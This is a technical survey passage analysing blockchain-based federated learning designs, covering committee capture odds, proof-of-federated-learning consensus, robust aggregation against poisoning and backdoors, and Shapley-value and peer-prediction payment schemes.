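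Other designs elect committees by money or reputation. *Decentralized Federated Learning Based on Committees and Blockchain* (Yang, 2022) ranks candidates by the accuracy of their past models and by a deposit. Yang points out that an attacker can register many accounts with large deposits, win control of the committee, do damage and withdraw the money, so the attack costs nothing. Yang therefore gives accuracy more weight than the deposit. This helps only if each account has to do its own training, because an attacker might otherwise train one good model and submit slightly altered copies from every account.

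*LiteChain* (2025) periodically elects its committee by reputation, and any device can dispute the feedback behind a reputation. A verifiable random function picks one organisation to settle each dispute using the ledger's records. A single arbiter is weak protection because, if a fifth of the organisations are malicious, they will settle about a fifth of the disputes.

### The argument from an honest first committee

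Li and colleagues argue that attackers can never take over BFLC if the first committee has an honest majority. A poisoned update gets into the model only if more than half of the committee members back it. Members win their seats through accepted updates, so a malicious member can join only if the previous committee had a malicious majority. That majority would have required a malicious majority in the committee before it, and so on back to the first.

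The argument depends on Li and colleagues' definition of a malicious node as one that submits bad updates. A device that trains honestly but plans to vote dishonestly later can win a seat without accomplices, because its good updates earn high scores.

It also assumes that honest members recognise every bad update. However, a bad update with hidden behaviour can score well on the members' ordinary data, and an honest committee would then give the attacker a seat.

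When a few hospitals that know each other found the network, it is plausible that the initial members are honest, but less clear that the membership stays honest. Li and colleagues describe founding nodes that admit new devices and check them against a blacklist of expelled devices. An attacker who returns under a new name is not on the list. In the journal version, they leave networks that anyone can join to future work.

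Finally, honest committee members have to stay honest for their whole term. Trainers need to know where to send their updates, so the members' identities are not secret, and an attacker has a full round to bribe them or break into their computers.

The experiment with colluding members tests only part of this argument. Malicious devices added random noise to their updates, and those on the committee gave each other's updates high scores, for example between 90% and 100%. BFLC withstood a much larger share of malicious devices than ordinary federated learning or a server that takes the median of each parameter. But an honest committee gives noisy updates low scores, so few of these devices can have won seats through election by score. The argument already excludes such attackers, so a harder test would include ones who train properly until they hold a committee majority.

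### The odds of capture

Li and colleagues consider such attackers in a separate calculation. They assume that all devices perform about equally well, which makes an election by score equivalent to a random draw. The attackers behave honestly until they happen to hold more than half of the committee seats, then attack.

Take a committee of five, drawn at random from a large network in which 20% of the devices are malicious. The attackers need three seats:

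$$\binom{5}{3}0.2^3\,0.8^2 + \binom{5}{4}0.2^4\,0.8 + 0.2^5 = 0.0512 + 0.0064 + 0.0003 \approx 0.058$$

The attackers have a 5.8% chance of capturing the committee in any one round, but a network usually trains for many rounds and they need to succeed only once. If the network draws a new committee each round, the chance that they capture at least one in 50 rounds is $1 - 0.942^{50}$, or about 95%. On average, they would first succeed after about 17 rounds.

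The table shows how the chance of capture changes with committee size. Each cell gives the chance in one round, then over 50 rounds.

| Seats | 20% malicious | 30% malicious | 40% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.8%, then 95% | 16%, then over 99% | 32%, then over 99% |
| 15 | 0.4%, then 19% | 5.0%, then 92% | 21%, then over 99% |
| 51 | below 0.001%, then below 0.01% | 0.14%, then 7% | 7.4%, then 98% |

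Li and colleagues are much more optimistic. They plot the chance of capture for a network of 1,000 participating nodes and find that it becomes noticeable only when more than half of the nodes are malicious, which they compare to the 51% attack on proof-of-work. One reason is that 1,000 nodes allow very large committees. With 400 seats and 40% malicious nodes, the chance of capture is less than one in ten million per round. The other reason is that the plot covers a single round. With 100 seats and the same share of malicious nodes, the chance is about 1.3% per round, which looks like zero on a chart that runs to 100% but adds up to 47% over 50 rounds.

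The paper's own attack test had 18 committee seats and 90 active devices. If 30% of those devices were patient attackers, they would win a majority of seats in about 1.1% of rounds and would have a 42% chance of doing so at least once in 50 rounds.

A single capture can also be permanent, because a captured committee gives its allies the highest scores and so elects them as its successors. This is Li and colleagues' argument in reverse. The ban on consecutive terms doesn't prevent it. Suppose the same 90 devices take part in every round and 27 of them are malicious, of which 10 have just won a majority of the 18 seats. The other 17 attackers take 17 seats in the next round, the original 10 return with a majority in the round after that, and the two groups can alternate indefinitely. *Enhancing Split Learning with Sharded and Blockchain-Enabled SplitFed Approaches* (2025), a recent design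 that also uses median scores, bars members from consecutive terms to reduce the risk of collusion, but two groups could get around the ban in the same way.

Li and colleagues add that the chain stores all old models, so the network can always go back to an earlier one. But somebody has to notice the attack first, and in BFLC the committee decides what goes into the next block. Outside intervention would have to come from the founding nodes.

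Larger committees are much safer when attackers make up well under a third of the network. *Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale* (2025) illustrates its design with a committee of seven, which can tolerate two faulty members under Byzantine voting, but recommends 20 to 100 members for real systems. If 20% of the network is malicious, a random committee of seven has three or more malicious members 15% of the time. A committee of 100 exceeds its limit of 33 only about 0.07% of the time, but all 100 members have to check the updates and exchange votes.

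### Adding a second committee

*A Blockchain-based Decentralized Federated Learning Framework with Dual-Committees Consensus* (2023) proposes BFLDC, which gives committee seats to other nodes as well as high scorers, so that checking draws on more participants' data than it would with top scorers alone. The abstract reports that the experiments met the design's goals, but it gives no numbers and doesn't explain how the two committees' verdicts are combined.

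That rule would make a big difference to security. Suppose each committee has five members, drawn at random, and 20% of the network is malicious. If an update needs the approval of both committees, attackers must win a majority in both in the same round to pass a poisoned one. They have a 0.34% chance of doing so per round, or 15% over 50 rounds, compared with 95% over 50 rounds for a single committee of five. But they can block honest updates by winning a majority in either committee, which happens in 11% of rounds. If the ten members vote together instead, attackers need six seats to pass a poisoned update, which they get in 0.64% of rounds. BFLDC does not assign seats at random, so its odds may differ. An attacker could place its best-behaved devices in the high-scoring committee and use the others to fill the second one.

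One group can also combine the updates while another checks the result. This protects against members who alter the combined update after the validators have approved the individual ones. In *VFChain*, by Peng, Xu and colleagues, a committee combines the updates jointly and records proofs on the blockchain that others can verify. *Lightweight Blockchain-empowered Secure and Efficient Federated Edge Learning*, by Jin, Hu and colleagues, describes BEFL, a system that runs on machines such as mobile base stations. One node filters the updates, averages those that remain and proposes the new model. A committee of 15 then repeats the whole calculation and approves the block only if more than two-thirds of the members get the same result.

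Honest members always get the same result, because BEFL's filter runs the models on unlabelled data that every node holds. An altered aggregate therefore fails unless at least 11 of the 15 members are malicious. BFLC's scores, by contrast, depend on each member's private data, so nobody else can reproduce them. However, BEFL relies on the task's publisher to supply suitable data.

Jin and colleagues tested BEFL with a third of the nodes colluding. These nodes proposed models made of random numbers, voted for wrong blocks and voted against correct ones, but the shared model's accuracy did not suffer. This is consistent with the probabilities for a large network with randomly assigned seats, where a third of the nodes would win the 11 seats needed to pass a false block in only 0.18% of rounds. However, they would win the five seats needed to block a correct one in about 60% of rounds. BEFL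 eventually draws a new committee after a deadlock, so the attack causes delays, which a plot of accuracy against the number of rounds does not show. Votes are already slow, taking 92 seconds with 15 members and 185 seconds with 30 in a network of 100 nodes training on small colour photographs.

BEFL fills its 15 committee seats by a verifiable lottery weighted by stake. To make sure that enough nodes win, Jin and colleagues set the odds to produce about 45 winners, and the first 15 counted get the seats. If a third of the nodes are malicious, about 15 of the winners are too. In a scenario the test did not cover, attackers with fast connections could announce their wins first and fill the entire committee, even though the draw was fair.

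### BlockDFL: two layers of scoring

In *BlockDFL* (Qin, Yan and colleagues, 2022), aggregators and verifiers have different jobs and apply different tests. In the main experiments, 50 participants start with 10 units of stake each. Each round, the hash of the last block determines which 8 become aggregators and then which 7 become verifiers, with chances proportional to stake, and the other 35 train.

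Each aggregator independently samples 15 of the updates it receives, favouring senders with more stake, and tests each on a random fifth of its own training data. It discards the worse half and randomly draws five of the rest, with better odds for the more accurate ones. It then averages those five to produce its candidate for the round's global update.

The verifiers then compare the eight candidates using Krum, which adds up the squared distances between a candidate and its nearest neighbours. A low total means the candidate lies close to several others. A verifier approves a candidate only if its total is lower than those of at least two-thirds of the eight, so in practice only the two most central candidates can pass. The lead verifier puts the candidates to a vote one at a time, and the first to get more than two-thirds of the votes (at least 5 of 7) goes into the block. Its aggregator,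 the trainers behind it and the verifiers who voted for it each earn 5 units of stake. If no candidate passes, the block stays empty and the model does not change.

Without attackers, BlockDFL matched the accuracy of ordinary federated learning on handwritten digits (99.29% against 99.28%) and came close on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs (87.41% against 87.84%). Qin and colleagues then made up to 60% of the participants malicious. The malicious participants trained on false labels, such as cats marked as dogs. As aggregators they combined the worst updates they had, and as verifiers they voted the opposite way from honest ones. With up to 40% malicious participants, accuracy stayed fairly steady, and almost none of the later global updates contained a poisoned update. On CIFAR-10 with non-IID data, slightly more poisoned updates got through, but they had little effect on accuracy.

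Byzantine voting fails once a third of the voters are faulty, but Qin and colleagues explain that the system can tolerate 40% malicious participants because stake shifts toward honest ones over time. With equal stakes and 20 malicious participants among 50, honest verifiers hold the five seats they need in about 41% of rounds, and attackers do in 8%. In the rest, neither side can pass anything. Honest participants therefore collect most of the new stake, which makes them more likely to get important roles in later rounds. Qin and colleagues' measurements confirm that the attackers' share of the stake fell during training, as long as attackers made up no more than 40% of participants.

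The system therefore has to survive its early rounds, when about one in six of the first approved blocks would go to the attackers. Each block adds 55 to 65 units of stake to an initial total of 500, so an unlucky start could shift the balance noticeably. The figures for accuracy and successful attacks are averages over five runs and cover only the last fifth of the rounds, so they leave out any damage done before the stakes had shifted.

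The attackers in these experiments also cheated from the first round and lost their stake as a result. If they had behaved honestly for 100 rounds and kept 40% of the total stake, that total would have grown to about 6,500 units. Each new block would then add less than 1% to it, compared with more than 10% at the start, so the defence would have had little effect by the time they attacked. By the same arithmetic as above, they would have roughly a three-in-four chance of passing at least one poisoned block in the next 20 rounds.

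Using Krum adds another risk. Krum compares each candidate with its nearest neighbours, and the number of neighbours depends on the expected share of attackers. With eight candidates and an expected share of 40%, the formula gives 2.8, which means two or three neighbours in practice. If it is two, three malicious aggregators that submit nearly identical poisoned candidates will look the most central, and honest verifiers will vote for one of them. Qin and colleagues' malicious aggregators did not coordinate in this way.

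### Committees only for disputes

BFLC, BEFL and BlockDFL call a committee in every round, which gives attackers another chance at selection each time. DICE, the system by Lin and colleagues, splits the checking and combining of updates into a tree of smaller tasks, so that a validator no longer has to process every update. When validators disagree about a task, it goes to a committee chosen at random from validators who have locked up a deposit. Validators first publish only a hash of their result and reveal the full result once the network has settled on a winning hash, so a lazy validator cannot copy an honest one's work.

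Drawing fewer committees gives attackers fewer chances to capture one, but they can create a dispute whenever they want another draw. Lin and colleagues discourage this by penalising validators who cause conflicts. The penalty works as long as the committee can tell who caused the conflict. If colluders hold a majority on the committee, an honest validator who objected to their result would be penalised instead.

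## Can the training itself serve as the consensus work?

Stake and committees save energy by dropping the race that proof-of-work requires. Another family of designs keeps the race but has computers train models instead of guessing hashes, and whoever trains the best model adds the next block. *Proof of Federated Learning* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) was the first to do this with federated learning. Bitcoin miners mostly work in pools, where a manager coordinates the work and divides the rewards. Qu and colleagues point out that this resembles federated learning, where a server coordinates the participants. In their system, each pool trains its own model by federated learning and competes with the other pools.

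### One round of Proof of Federated Learning

A requester, meaning anyone who needs a model, posts the task and a reward on a platform. The platform picks the task with the highest reward, and all the pools work on it until a deadline. Pool members train on their own data or on data the pool has bought, then send encrypted updates to the pool's manager, who combines them and starts another round if there is time. The manager then measures the model's accuracy on the requester's test data and publishes a block that states the result.

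Every node with a full copy of the ledger sorts the blocks by claimed accuracy and tests the top model first. If the claim is true, that pool wins and the nodes skip the remaining models. If it is false, they test the next one. The winning pool adds its block to the chain and delivers its model to the requester for the reward. In Qu and colleagues' simulation, testing a model on 10,000 records took about 1.7 seconds, and sorting took microseconds even with 9,364 blocks, one for each Bitcoin node at the time.

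A pool gains nothing by overstating its accuracy, but doing so can waste other nodes' time. A thousand blocks with a falsely reported accuracy of 100% would keep each node busy for nearly half an hour, and Qu and colleagues describe no fee for submitting a block. Much of the energy is also still wasted. If ten pools do the same amount of training, the requester receives one model and the work of the other nine is lost.

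### Why a model makes a poor puzzle

A node can check a hash puzzle from the block alone, but to check a model it has to run the model on test data. This takes 1.7 seconds, which is short compared with hours of training. The test data are the bigger problem. If the pools see the data before the deadline, they can train on them, and a model that has memorised the answers gets a perfect score but is no use on new data. If the nodes never see the data, they have to take the score on trust. A rival could also copy a model that is published early, alter it slightly and submit it as its own.

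Qu and colleagues try to let others test a model without revealing the data or the model. The requester encrypts the test records with homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. The pool runs the records through the first set of weights in its network, adds random numbers to hide the results and sends them to the requester, who decrypts and returns them. The pool subtracts the random numbers and calculates the rest of the network on unencrypted numbers. The two sides then compare the predicted and true labels using a protocol that reveals only the number of matches.

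This protects the pool's model better than it protects the test data. The pool sees the results of the first step unencrypted, and it chose the weights that produced them. In Qu and colleagues' example network, each record has 256 values and the first step computes 16 sums from them. A dishonest pool could set the weights so that each sum equals one of the values, and so read 16 values per test. Sixteen such tests would reveal the whole record, and Qu and colleagues have pools test their models after every epoch.

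The encryption is also slow. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *A Platform-Free Proof of Federated Learning Consensus Mechanism for Sustainable Blockchains*, put the time a pool needs to evaluate its model at about 1.7 million seconds, or 20 days. The 1.7-second check can hardly include such a calculation.

Even a perfect test would not tie a trained model to a particular block. The answer to a hash puzzle fits only one block because the block's contents are part of the puzzle. Anyone who wants to replace an old block must therefore redo the work, which protects a proof-of-work ledger from being rewritten. When training is the work, the winning pool could attach the same model to a second block with different transactions, without further training. Wang and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

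Rangwala and colleagues describe a variant that keeps a hash puzzle but makes it easier for miners with better models. It scales the puzzle's target by $e^{-\alpha L}$, where $L$ is the model's loss (a measure of its error) and $\alpha$ sets how much the loss matters. With $\alpha = 1$, a miner whose loss is 0.2 finds a valid hash about 2.7 times as fast as an equally powerful miner whose loss is 1.2. The hash again ties the work to the block, but miners must again spend electricity on guesses, and somebody still has to verify the loss.

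### Removing the platform

The platform in Qu and colleagues' design acts as a central server. Wang and colleagues warn that it could break down or show tasks early to favoured pools. Their version moves the platform's work to the blockchain and replaces the encrypted test with a simpler method in which both sides commit to their files before either reveals them.

The requester locks up the reward and publishes the task with a hash of the test data. Each pool trains a model and submits the model's hash and a small fee before a deadline. After the deadline, the requester releases the test data and the pools release their models. A pool can't fit its model to the test data or copy a rival's model, because it has already committed to its own model by submitting the hash. A requester that never releases the test data loses the reward.

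A committee of validators then tests and ranks all the models. The best pool gets the reward, pools above a quality threshold get their fee back, and the validators share the remaining fees. Participants also receive credits, which act as earned stake. In the simulations, everyone starts with 1 credit. Each member of the winning pool gains 4, each honest validator 2, and each member of the other pools above the threshold 1.

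A verifiable lottery weighted by credit fills the committee. For a committee of $V$ seats, a node with $c_n$ of the network's $C$ credits should win a seat with probability

$$p_n = V \cdot \frac{c_n}{C}$$

With 20 committee seats and 400 credits, a node with 8 credits has a 40% chance of a seat and a newcomer with 1 credit has a 5% chance. Wang and colleagues' formula also divides by the number of accounts, but this is probably a mistake, because it would give an average committee of less than one member. The committee agrees on the block by Byzantine voting, with new members at each stage. As usual for this kind of voting, it is secure only if attackers hold less than a third of the credits.

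Wang and colleagues ran a prototype with 100 miners, 20% of them malicious, on 20 cloud machines in five regions. Blocks took 18 to 25 seconds to confirm. Voting took up most of that time, and validators took about five seconds on average to test the models.

The commitments protect against outsiders, but the requester knows the test data from the start. It could publish a task, have its own pool train on the test data and submit a model with a perfect score. Honest validators would find nothing wrong, since the hashes match and the model arrived on time. The requester would pay the reward to itself, lose little more than a small hosting fee and collect 4 credits for every member of its pool. Wang and colleagues consider only trainers who wait for the test data to be released.

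Credits are also easy to get early on. Each pool pays one fee, however many members it has, and each new account starts with one credit. In a network of 100 honest newcomers, an attacker with 50 accounts would hold a third of the credits.

In Qu and colleagues' design, the best model wins the right to write the block. In the platform-free version, the committee writes it, and members win their seats in a lottery based on credits, some of which they earned by validating rather than training. Training still earns rewards and influence, but an attacker who wants to alter the ledger needs credits, as under any other form of earned stake. The system also needs a steady supply of tasks from customers, because each block completes one. At 20 seconds a block, the network would use up more than 4,000 tasks a day, and when the queue is empty, it goes back to proof-of-work.

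### Judging models without a shared test set

In *Proof-of-Collaborative-Learning*, Sokhankhosh and Rouhani (2024) remove the requester's test data altogether. They also object that in Proof of Federated Learning a winning pool doesn't share its model with the others, which gives early winners a lasting advantage. In their system, all the miners train the same shared model, and several win each round.

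Each miner trains a model, then submits a hash of it and a set of unlabeled test records. The miners then predict the labels of one another's records before a deadline that leaves just enough time to run the model once. Each miner knows the true labels of its own records, so it can rank the predictions, breaking ties by speed. A smart contract counts these rankings as votes. An aggregator then checks that the top $K$ miners' models match their hashes and averages them.

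Sokhankhosh and Rouhani tested this with ten miners, five winners per round and 20 rounds of training on CIFAR-10's colour photographs. Two attackers submitted models with every parameter set to zero, made their predictions by looking up the most similar training images, and voted for the worst predictions, but neither won a round.

A smarter attacker could probably win, because the hash fixes the model but nothing verifies that the predictions came from it. A miner could train one model properly, use it to answer the test questions, and commit to a second, poisoned model. The poisoned model would match its hash, so the aggregator would include it in the average. The reward rule would even favour this, since it pays winners according to how far their parameters lie from the new shared model. Colluding miners could also send each other the labels. The system also still needs an administrator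 to set the deadlines and an aggregator that runs outside the blockchain, and it restricts training to public datasets, which removes much of the reason for federated learning. Sokhankhosh and Rouhani suggest that votes or smart contracts could replace the administrator.

Proof of Federated Edge Learning, the method in *PoFEL* (2023), needs no test data at all. Its nodes are edge servers, such as base stations, each of which combines the models of nearby devices. The servers first commit to their combined models with hashes and signatures, so that none can copy another's, and then reveal them. Every server computes the new shared model from all of them and measures how closely each one points in the same direction, using cosine similarity:

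$$\cos(w_i, g) = \frac{w_i \cdot g}{\lVert w_i \rVert \, \lVert g \rVert}$$

Here $w_i$ is server $i$'s model and $g$ is the new shared model. On this basis, the servers vote for a leader, which writes the block. Each server's vote is weighted by its past scores.

A model's similarity to the shared model is easy to check, since every server can repeat the same arithmetic. But it measures how typical a model is, and a typical model can be bad. If the shared model is a plain average, an attacker can also pull it towards its own model. Suppose two honest servers submit (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) and an attacker submits (0, 10). The average is about (0.67, 3.37), and the attacker's model has a cosine similarity to it of 0.98, compared with about 0.2 and 0.3 for the honest ones. The scheme therefore depends on filtering the models or limiting their size before averaging.

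*Zero-Knowledge Proof-Based Consensus for Blockchain-Secured Federated Learning* (2025) keeps accuracy as the measure but shifts the heavy computation to the client submitting the model. Each client attaches a zero-knowledge proof to its model so that others can verify the stated accuracy without repeating the test. The clients go through the submissions from the highest accuracy down, and the first client whose proof gets votes from two-thirds of them becomes the leader. The leader verifies the remaining proofs, averages the models that pass and writes the block. The proof confirms the stated accuracy, but it can't show that the client never trained on the test data or that the model has no hidden behaviour.

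*Proof-of-Data* (2025) separates training from the accounting of who contributed what. Participants can keep training while the network settles contributions and rewards in periodic votes, so a slow check no longer delays the next model. The accounting then becomes the difficult part, because the nodes need some way to tell real data from invented data. Proof of Shapley also uses the contribution score to choose who writes the block.

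### Does picking the best pool keep poison out?

Proof of Federated Learning should also limit the damage from poisoned updates, though its designers did not test this. Pools train separately, so a poisoned update can damage only one pool's model, which should then lose the contest. García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in simulation in *Krum Federated Chain (KFC)*, using a version in which the winning model becomes every pool's starting point for the next round.

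The experiments split 200 clients among three pools to train on handwritten digits (EMNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), and 100 clients between two pools for CIFAR-10. The pool managers used a fifth of the usual test images to pick the winner. Attackers either trained on randomly changed labels or planted a backdoor that made the model give a chosen label to any image with a small pattern, such as a white square. They also multiplied their updates to cancel out the averaging, so an attacker in a pool of 50 would send an update 50 times as large.

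The table shows CIFAR-10 results after the last round. Backdoor success is the share of marked images that the model gave the attacker's label. A clean model scores about 10%, because a tenth of the images belong to that class.

| System | Accuracy under label attack: one attacker | Accuracy under label attack: one per pool | Backdoor success: one attacker | Backdoor success: one per pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
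| Ordinary federated learning | 29% | 62% | 97% | 97% |
| Proof-of-work or proof-of-stake | 69% | 80% | 97% | 99% |
| Proof of Federated Learning | 96% | 56–57% | 9–12% | 85–90% |
| Krum on a central server | 89% | 89% | 9% | 7% |
| Krum Federated Chain | 89% | 89% | 10% | 10% |

(The systems without pools faced two attackers in the "one per pool" columns. Some of their accuracies went up with the second attacker, which suggests how much a single round's figure can swing under attack.)

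Choosing the best pool worked very well against one attacker, because the enlarged update spoiled its own pool's model and the clean pool won. With an attacker in every pool, all the candidate models were poisoned, and the best one was only the least damaged. This took just two attackers among 100 clients, or three among 200.

An attacker that can choose its pools will therefore beat this defence easily. Randomly assigning clients to pools helps only when attackers are rare. With three pools of 67 clients, the chance that at least one pool has no attackers is 88% if 1% of clients are malicious, but 9% if 5% are.

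Krum Federated Chain adds a second filter inside each pool. The pool's manager uses Krum, the rule from BlockDFL, to pick a single update instead of averaging them. This stopped both attacks even with an attacker in every pool. But Krum on an ordinary server, with no pools or blockchain, did almost as well. In the backdoor test with all pools attacked, the combined system's accuracy on normal images was 99.2% for digits, 86.8% for clothing and 88.5% for photographs, compared with 98.5%, 85.0% and 88.3% for Krum alone. Most of the protection when every pool is attacked thus comes from Krum. The test also favored Krum, because García-Márquez and colleagues configured it for one attacker per pool and each pool had exactly one.

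### What robust aggregation costs

*Resilient Federated Chain* (García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso et al., 2026) turns the aggregation rule inside the pools and the measure for picking the winner into settings users can choose. The paper compares Krum with two similar rules, and accuracy with loss. The tests ran for 100 rounds with 75 clients each, on the same three datasets plus a non-IID one, in which each client held photographs of a single celebrity and the model had to tell whether the person was smiling.

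Without any attack, plain averaging inside pools reached 96% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while Krum reached 84%. A network that uses Krum as a precaution therefore loses 12 points of accuracy when there is no attack, because Krum discards all but one update per pool. The loss was only two or three points on the simpler digit and clothing images.

When attackers in every pool changed labels, plain averaging fell to 16% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 51% on the smile task, where guessing gets about 50%. Krum inside pools kept accuracy at 84% and 89%. Here the pools did improve on Krum alone, cutting its loss on the clothing images from 1.69 to 0.57, since the contest could discard the worse candidates. However, García-Márquez and colleagues made sure that at least one pool always had few enough attackers for its rule to work. The defence still needs one such pool, although that pool no longer has to be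 entirely clean.

The backdoor results are harder to interpret. With one pool attacked and plain averaging inside the pools, the final CIFAR-10 model scored 70% on the attacker's task, with a very high loss of 5.96. García-Márquez and colleagues interpret this as correct predictions with low confidence, which a confidence threshold could filter out. Low confidence cannot explain a loss that high, because a model that picks one label out of ten must give it a probability of at least 10%, so its loss on a correct prediction is at most 2.3. The high average must come from the other 30% of cases, where the model gave the attacker's label almost no probability. One explanation would be that the attacker's test set contains ordinary images with their true labels, which a clean model gets right. The defence would then have worked, and the 70% would be little evidence of a backdoor.

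But the same run shows that poisoning can succeed temporarily. When the pools competed on loss, the shared model reached 94% on the attacker's task and its loss on that task fell as low as 0.27, so it had evidently learned the backdoor. Later rounds removed it, but a network that stopped training before then would have kept it. When the pools competed on accuracy, the model never exceeded 73% on the attacker's task. An attacker who weakened the poison to avoid hurting the pool's accuracy might win more often, but neither study tested this.

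Both studies also assume honest pool managers. Every manager measures its model on the same validation images (2,000 for CIFAR-10 in the 2025 tests). A dishonest manager could train on those images, plant a backdoor and repeatedly win with the highest score, whatever rule the other pools use.

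## How is pay tied to what each participant contributed?

Proof of Federated Learning pays only the pool with the best model. A network that wants to keep all its useful participants has to divide the money among them, so it has to measure what each one contributed. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya (2025), in *Incentive-Based Federated Learning*, distinguish obedient participants, who follow the protocol whatever it pays, from rational ones, who break it when that pays better. They consider obedience unrealistic, so a payment rule has to work even when participants look for ways to earn more without training better.

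### Dividing 90 tokens among three clinics

Suppose clinics A, B and C train a model for a buyer. A and B hold identical data, which add 60 tokens to the model's value whether one or both of them contribute. C holds different data, which add 30 tokens whether or not the others contribute. The model all three train is worth 90 tokens, and the buyer pays that amount. A and B have 600 records each, and C has 300.

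*Democratizing Federated Learning with Blockchain and Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Witt, Toyoda and colleagues, 2026) reviews the usual ways of measuring contributions. The table applies the main ones to the clinics.

| Basis of pay | A | B | C | How a participant can exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported effort (number of records) | 36 | 36 | 18 | Claim more records |
| Validation score of each clinic's own model | 36 | 36 | 18 | Train on the test data |
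| Leave-one-out (value lost if the clinic leaves) | 0 | 0 | 30 | Make sure nobody else has similar data |
| Shapley value | 30 | 30 | 30 | Register twice |
| Agreement with peers | High | High | Low | Copy whatever the peers are likely to answer |

BlockFL and VBFL both pay participants for the effort they report, which takes almost no computation to calculate but relies on numbers the participants supply themselves. Validation scores are harder to fake, but because each model is scored separately, they reward the same data twice, and participant C gets only 18 tokens for data that nobody else has.

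Leave-one-out measures marginal contribution, which is how much the model's value changes when a participant is added to the others. A and B each earn nothing because either can replace the other. The buyer would then pay 30 tokens for a model worth 90. If A and B both leave as a result, the model's value falls to 30. Some networks pay by reputation instead, but they have to update reputation with one of these measures, so they have the same faults as the measure they use.

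### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley, a mathematician and economist, proposed a way around the replacement problem in 1953. Imagine that the participants join one at a time and that each receives the value it adds on joining. The Shapley value is a participant's average over all possible orders. For a set $I$ of $N$ participants, it is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{S \subseteq I \setminus \{i\}} \frac{U(S \cup \{i\}) - U(S)}{\binom{N-1}{|S|}}$$

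Here $S$ runs over every group that participant $i$ could join, including the empty one, and $U(S)$ is the value of the model that group $S$ produces. The binomial coefficient counts the groups of the same size as $S$, so each size carries equal weight.

Clinic A adds 60 tokens if it joins before clinic B and nothing if it joins after, whether or not clinic C has already joined. A joins before B in half of all possible orders, so its average over all orders, which is its share, is 30 tokens. B's share is also 30 by the same reasoning. C adds 30 in every order, so each clinic gets 30.

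Under Shapley's rule, the shares add up to the full value. Participants that contribute equally get equal shares, and a participant that never adds anything gets nothing. Shapley proved that this is the only additive rule with these properties, where additive means that a participant's share for two jobs together equals the sum of its shares for each. But the properties apply to accounts, and one person can own several.

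Suppose A's owner registers a second clinic, A2, with the same data. Three accounts now hold identical data. Each joins before the other two in a third of all orders, so each gets 20 tokens. A's owner collects 40, while B's share falls from 30 to 20, although the model is no better. With $k$ accounts, the owner collects $60k/(k+1)$ tokens, so nine accounts would earn 54 and leave B with 6. Validators have no reason to reject A2, because it sends a genuine update computed from real data.

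Copying another participant's update pays even better here. If A's owner sees C's update before the deadline and submits a copy from a second account, the copy takes half of C's 30 tokens and the owner collects 45 in total. A network that pays by Shapley value therefore needs to hide updates until all participants have committed to their own, and to reliably identify its members.

### Making the calculation produce the block

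The exact formula requires a value for every possible group. Ten participants can form 1,024 groups, counting the empty one, and 50 can form about a million billion. Training a separate model for each would be impractical, so designs usually average the updates that each group's members have already sent, a method called one-round reconstruction. The averaged model for each group must still be tested.

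Sampling reduces the number of tests. The evaluator adds the updates one at a time in a random order, tests the model after each and credits each participant with the change its update made. It repeats this for many orders and averages the credits. In the clinic example, A's credit in any single order is either 60 or 0, so an average over 100 orders is typically within 3 tokens of the true 30. Reducing that error to 1 token takes 900 orders. With ten participants, 100 orders require about as many tests as the exact calculation, so sampling helps mainly in larger networks.

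FedCoin, a payment system from 2020, uses a consensus method called Proof of Shapley, in which nodes compute Shapley values instead of guessing hashes. The results determine how much each data owner is paid. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *PoShapley-BCFL*, built and tested a version in which all participants sample orders in parallel. A smart contract keeps a shared list of everyone's estimated Shapley values, which start at zero. After each order, a participant sends its own estimates to the contract. If every estimate is within 0.01 of its value on the shared list, the participant wins the round and publishes the block. Otherwise, the contract moves the shared list halfway towards the submitted estimates, and the participant samples another order.

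The winner then averages the updates with the highest Shapley values, weighting them in proportion to those values. These values also determine pay and, indirectly, who writes the block.

However, the contract checks only whether a list is close to the shared one, so a participant can pass without testing any models. Suppose a participant invents a list that differs from the shared one by up to 0.5. Each submission of that list halves the gap, so the seventh passes if nobody else submits in between. Other participants verify the block before accepting it, but Cheng and colleagues do not define this check, and a thorough one would repeat the sampling. The starting values cause another problem late in training, when each update improves the model only slightly. If all the true values are below 0.01, a list of zeros passes immediately. Cheng and colleagues note that contributions shrink as training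 converges and plan to make the threshold adjustable.

In an experiment with ten participants on handwritten digits, the system's estimates were closer to the exact Shapley values than those of two rival methods. When the images were divided equally and at random, for example, the average Euclidean distance from the exact values was 0.056, compared with 0.071 and 0.092 for the rivals. For a given number of orders, the number of tests grows in proportion to the number of participants. One rival was faster with up to seven participants, but its running time grew exponentially.

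In another test, two of the ten participants submitted random parameters. Weighting by Shapley value kept accuracy close to the level reached without an attack, and far above the level reached with ordinary weighting by data size. Random parameters make a model worse, so they get a low score regardless of the order in which updates are added. The experiment did not include participants who invented their estimates, copied updates or registered twice.

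### Paying for agreement

Peer prediction pays participants according to how well their answers match those of others, without measuring the model's value. It was developed for crowdsourcing, where nobody knows the right answers in advance. Witt and colleagues propose it for federated learning because a smart contract could compute the payments with a few whole-number operations.

In this design, clients register on the blockchain, possibly with a deposit, and train their models. Each client then predicts labels for a public set of test records and commits to them by publishing a hash of the labels combined with a random number, so that nobody can guess them. A verifiable lottery pairs the clients, who then reveal their labels. A second draw picks which records to score, and a smart contract computes the scores and pays the clients.

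If clients were paid only for agreeing, two of them could earn the maximum by giving the same answer every time. Multi-task peer prediction therefore also checks how often their answers agree on different records. In the simplest version, the payment is the rate of agreement on the same record (the bonus task) minus the rate on different records (the penalty tasks).

Suppose half the test images show cats and half show dogs, and two honest clients each label 90% correctly, with independent mistakes. They agree on the same image 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) and on different images 50% of the time, so each earns the difference, 0.32, per bonus task. A client that guesses at random earns nothing on average. Two clients that always answer "cat" also earn nothing, because they agree as often on different images as on the same image.

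The aim is an informed-truthful scoring rule, under which honest reporting pays at least as much as any other strategy and ties only with strategies that also use what the client has learned. The rule works if clients have no easy substitute for their own training, but in federated learning they can use the current shared model, which they receive every round.

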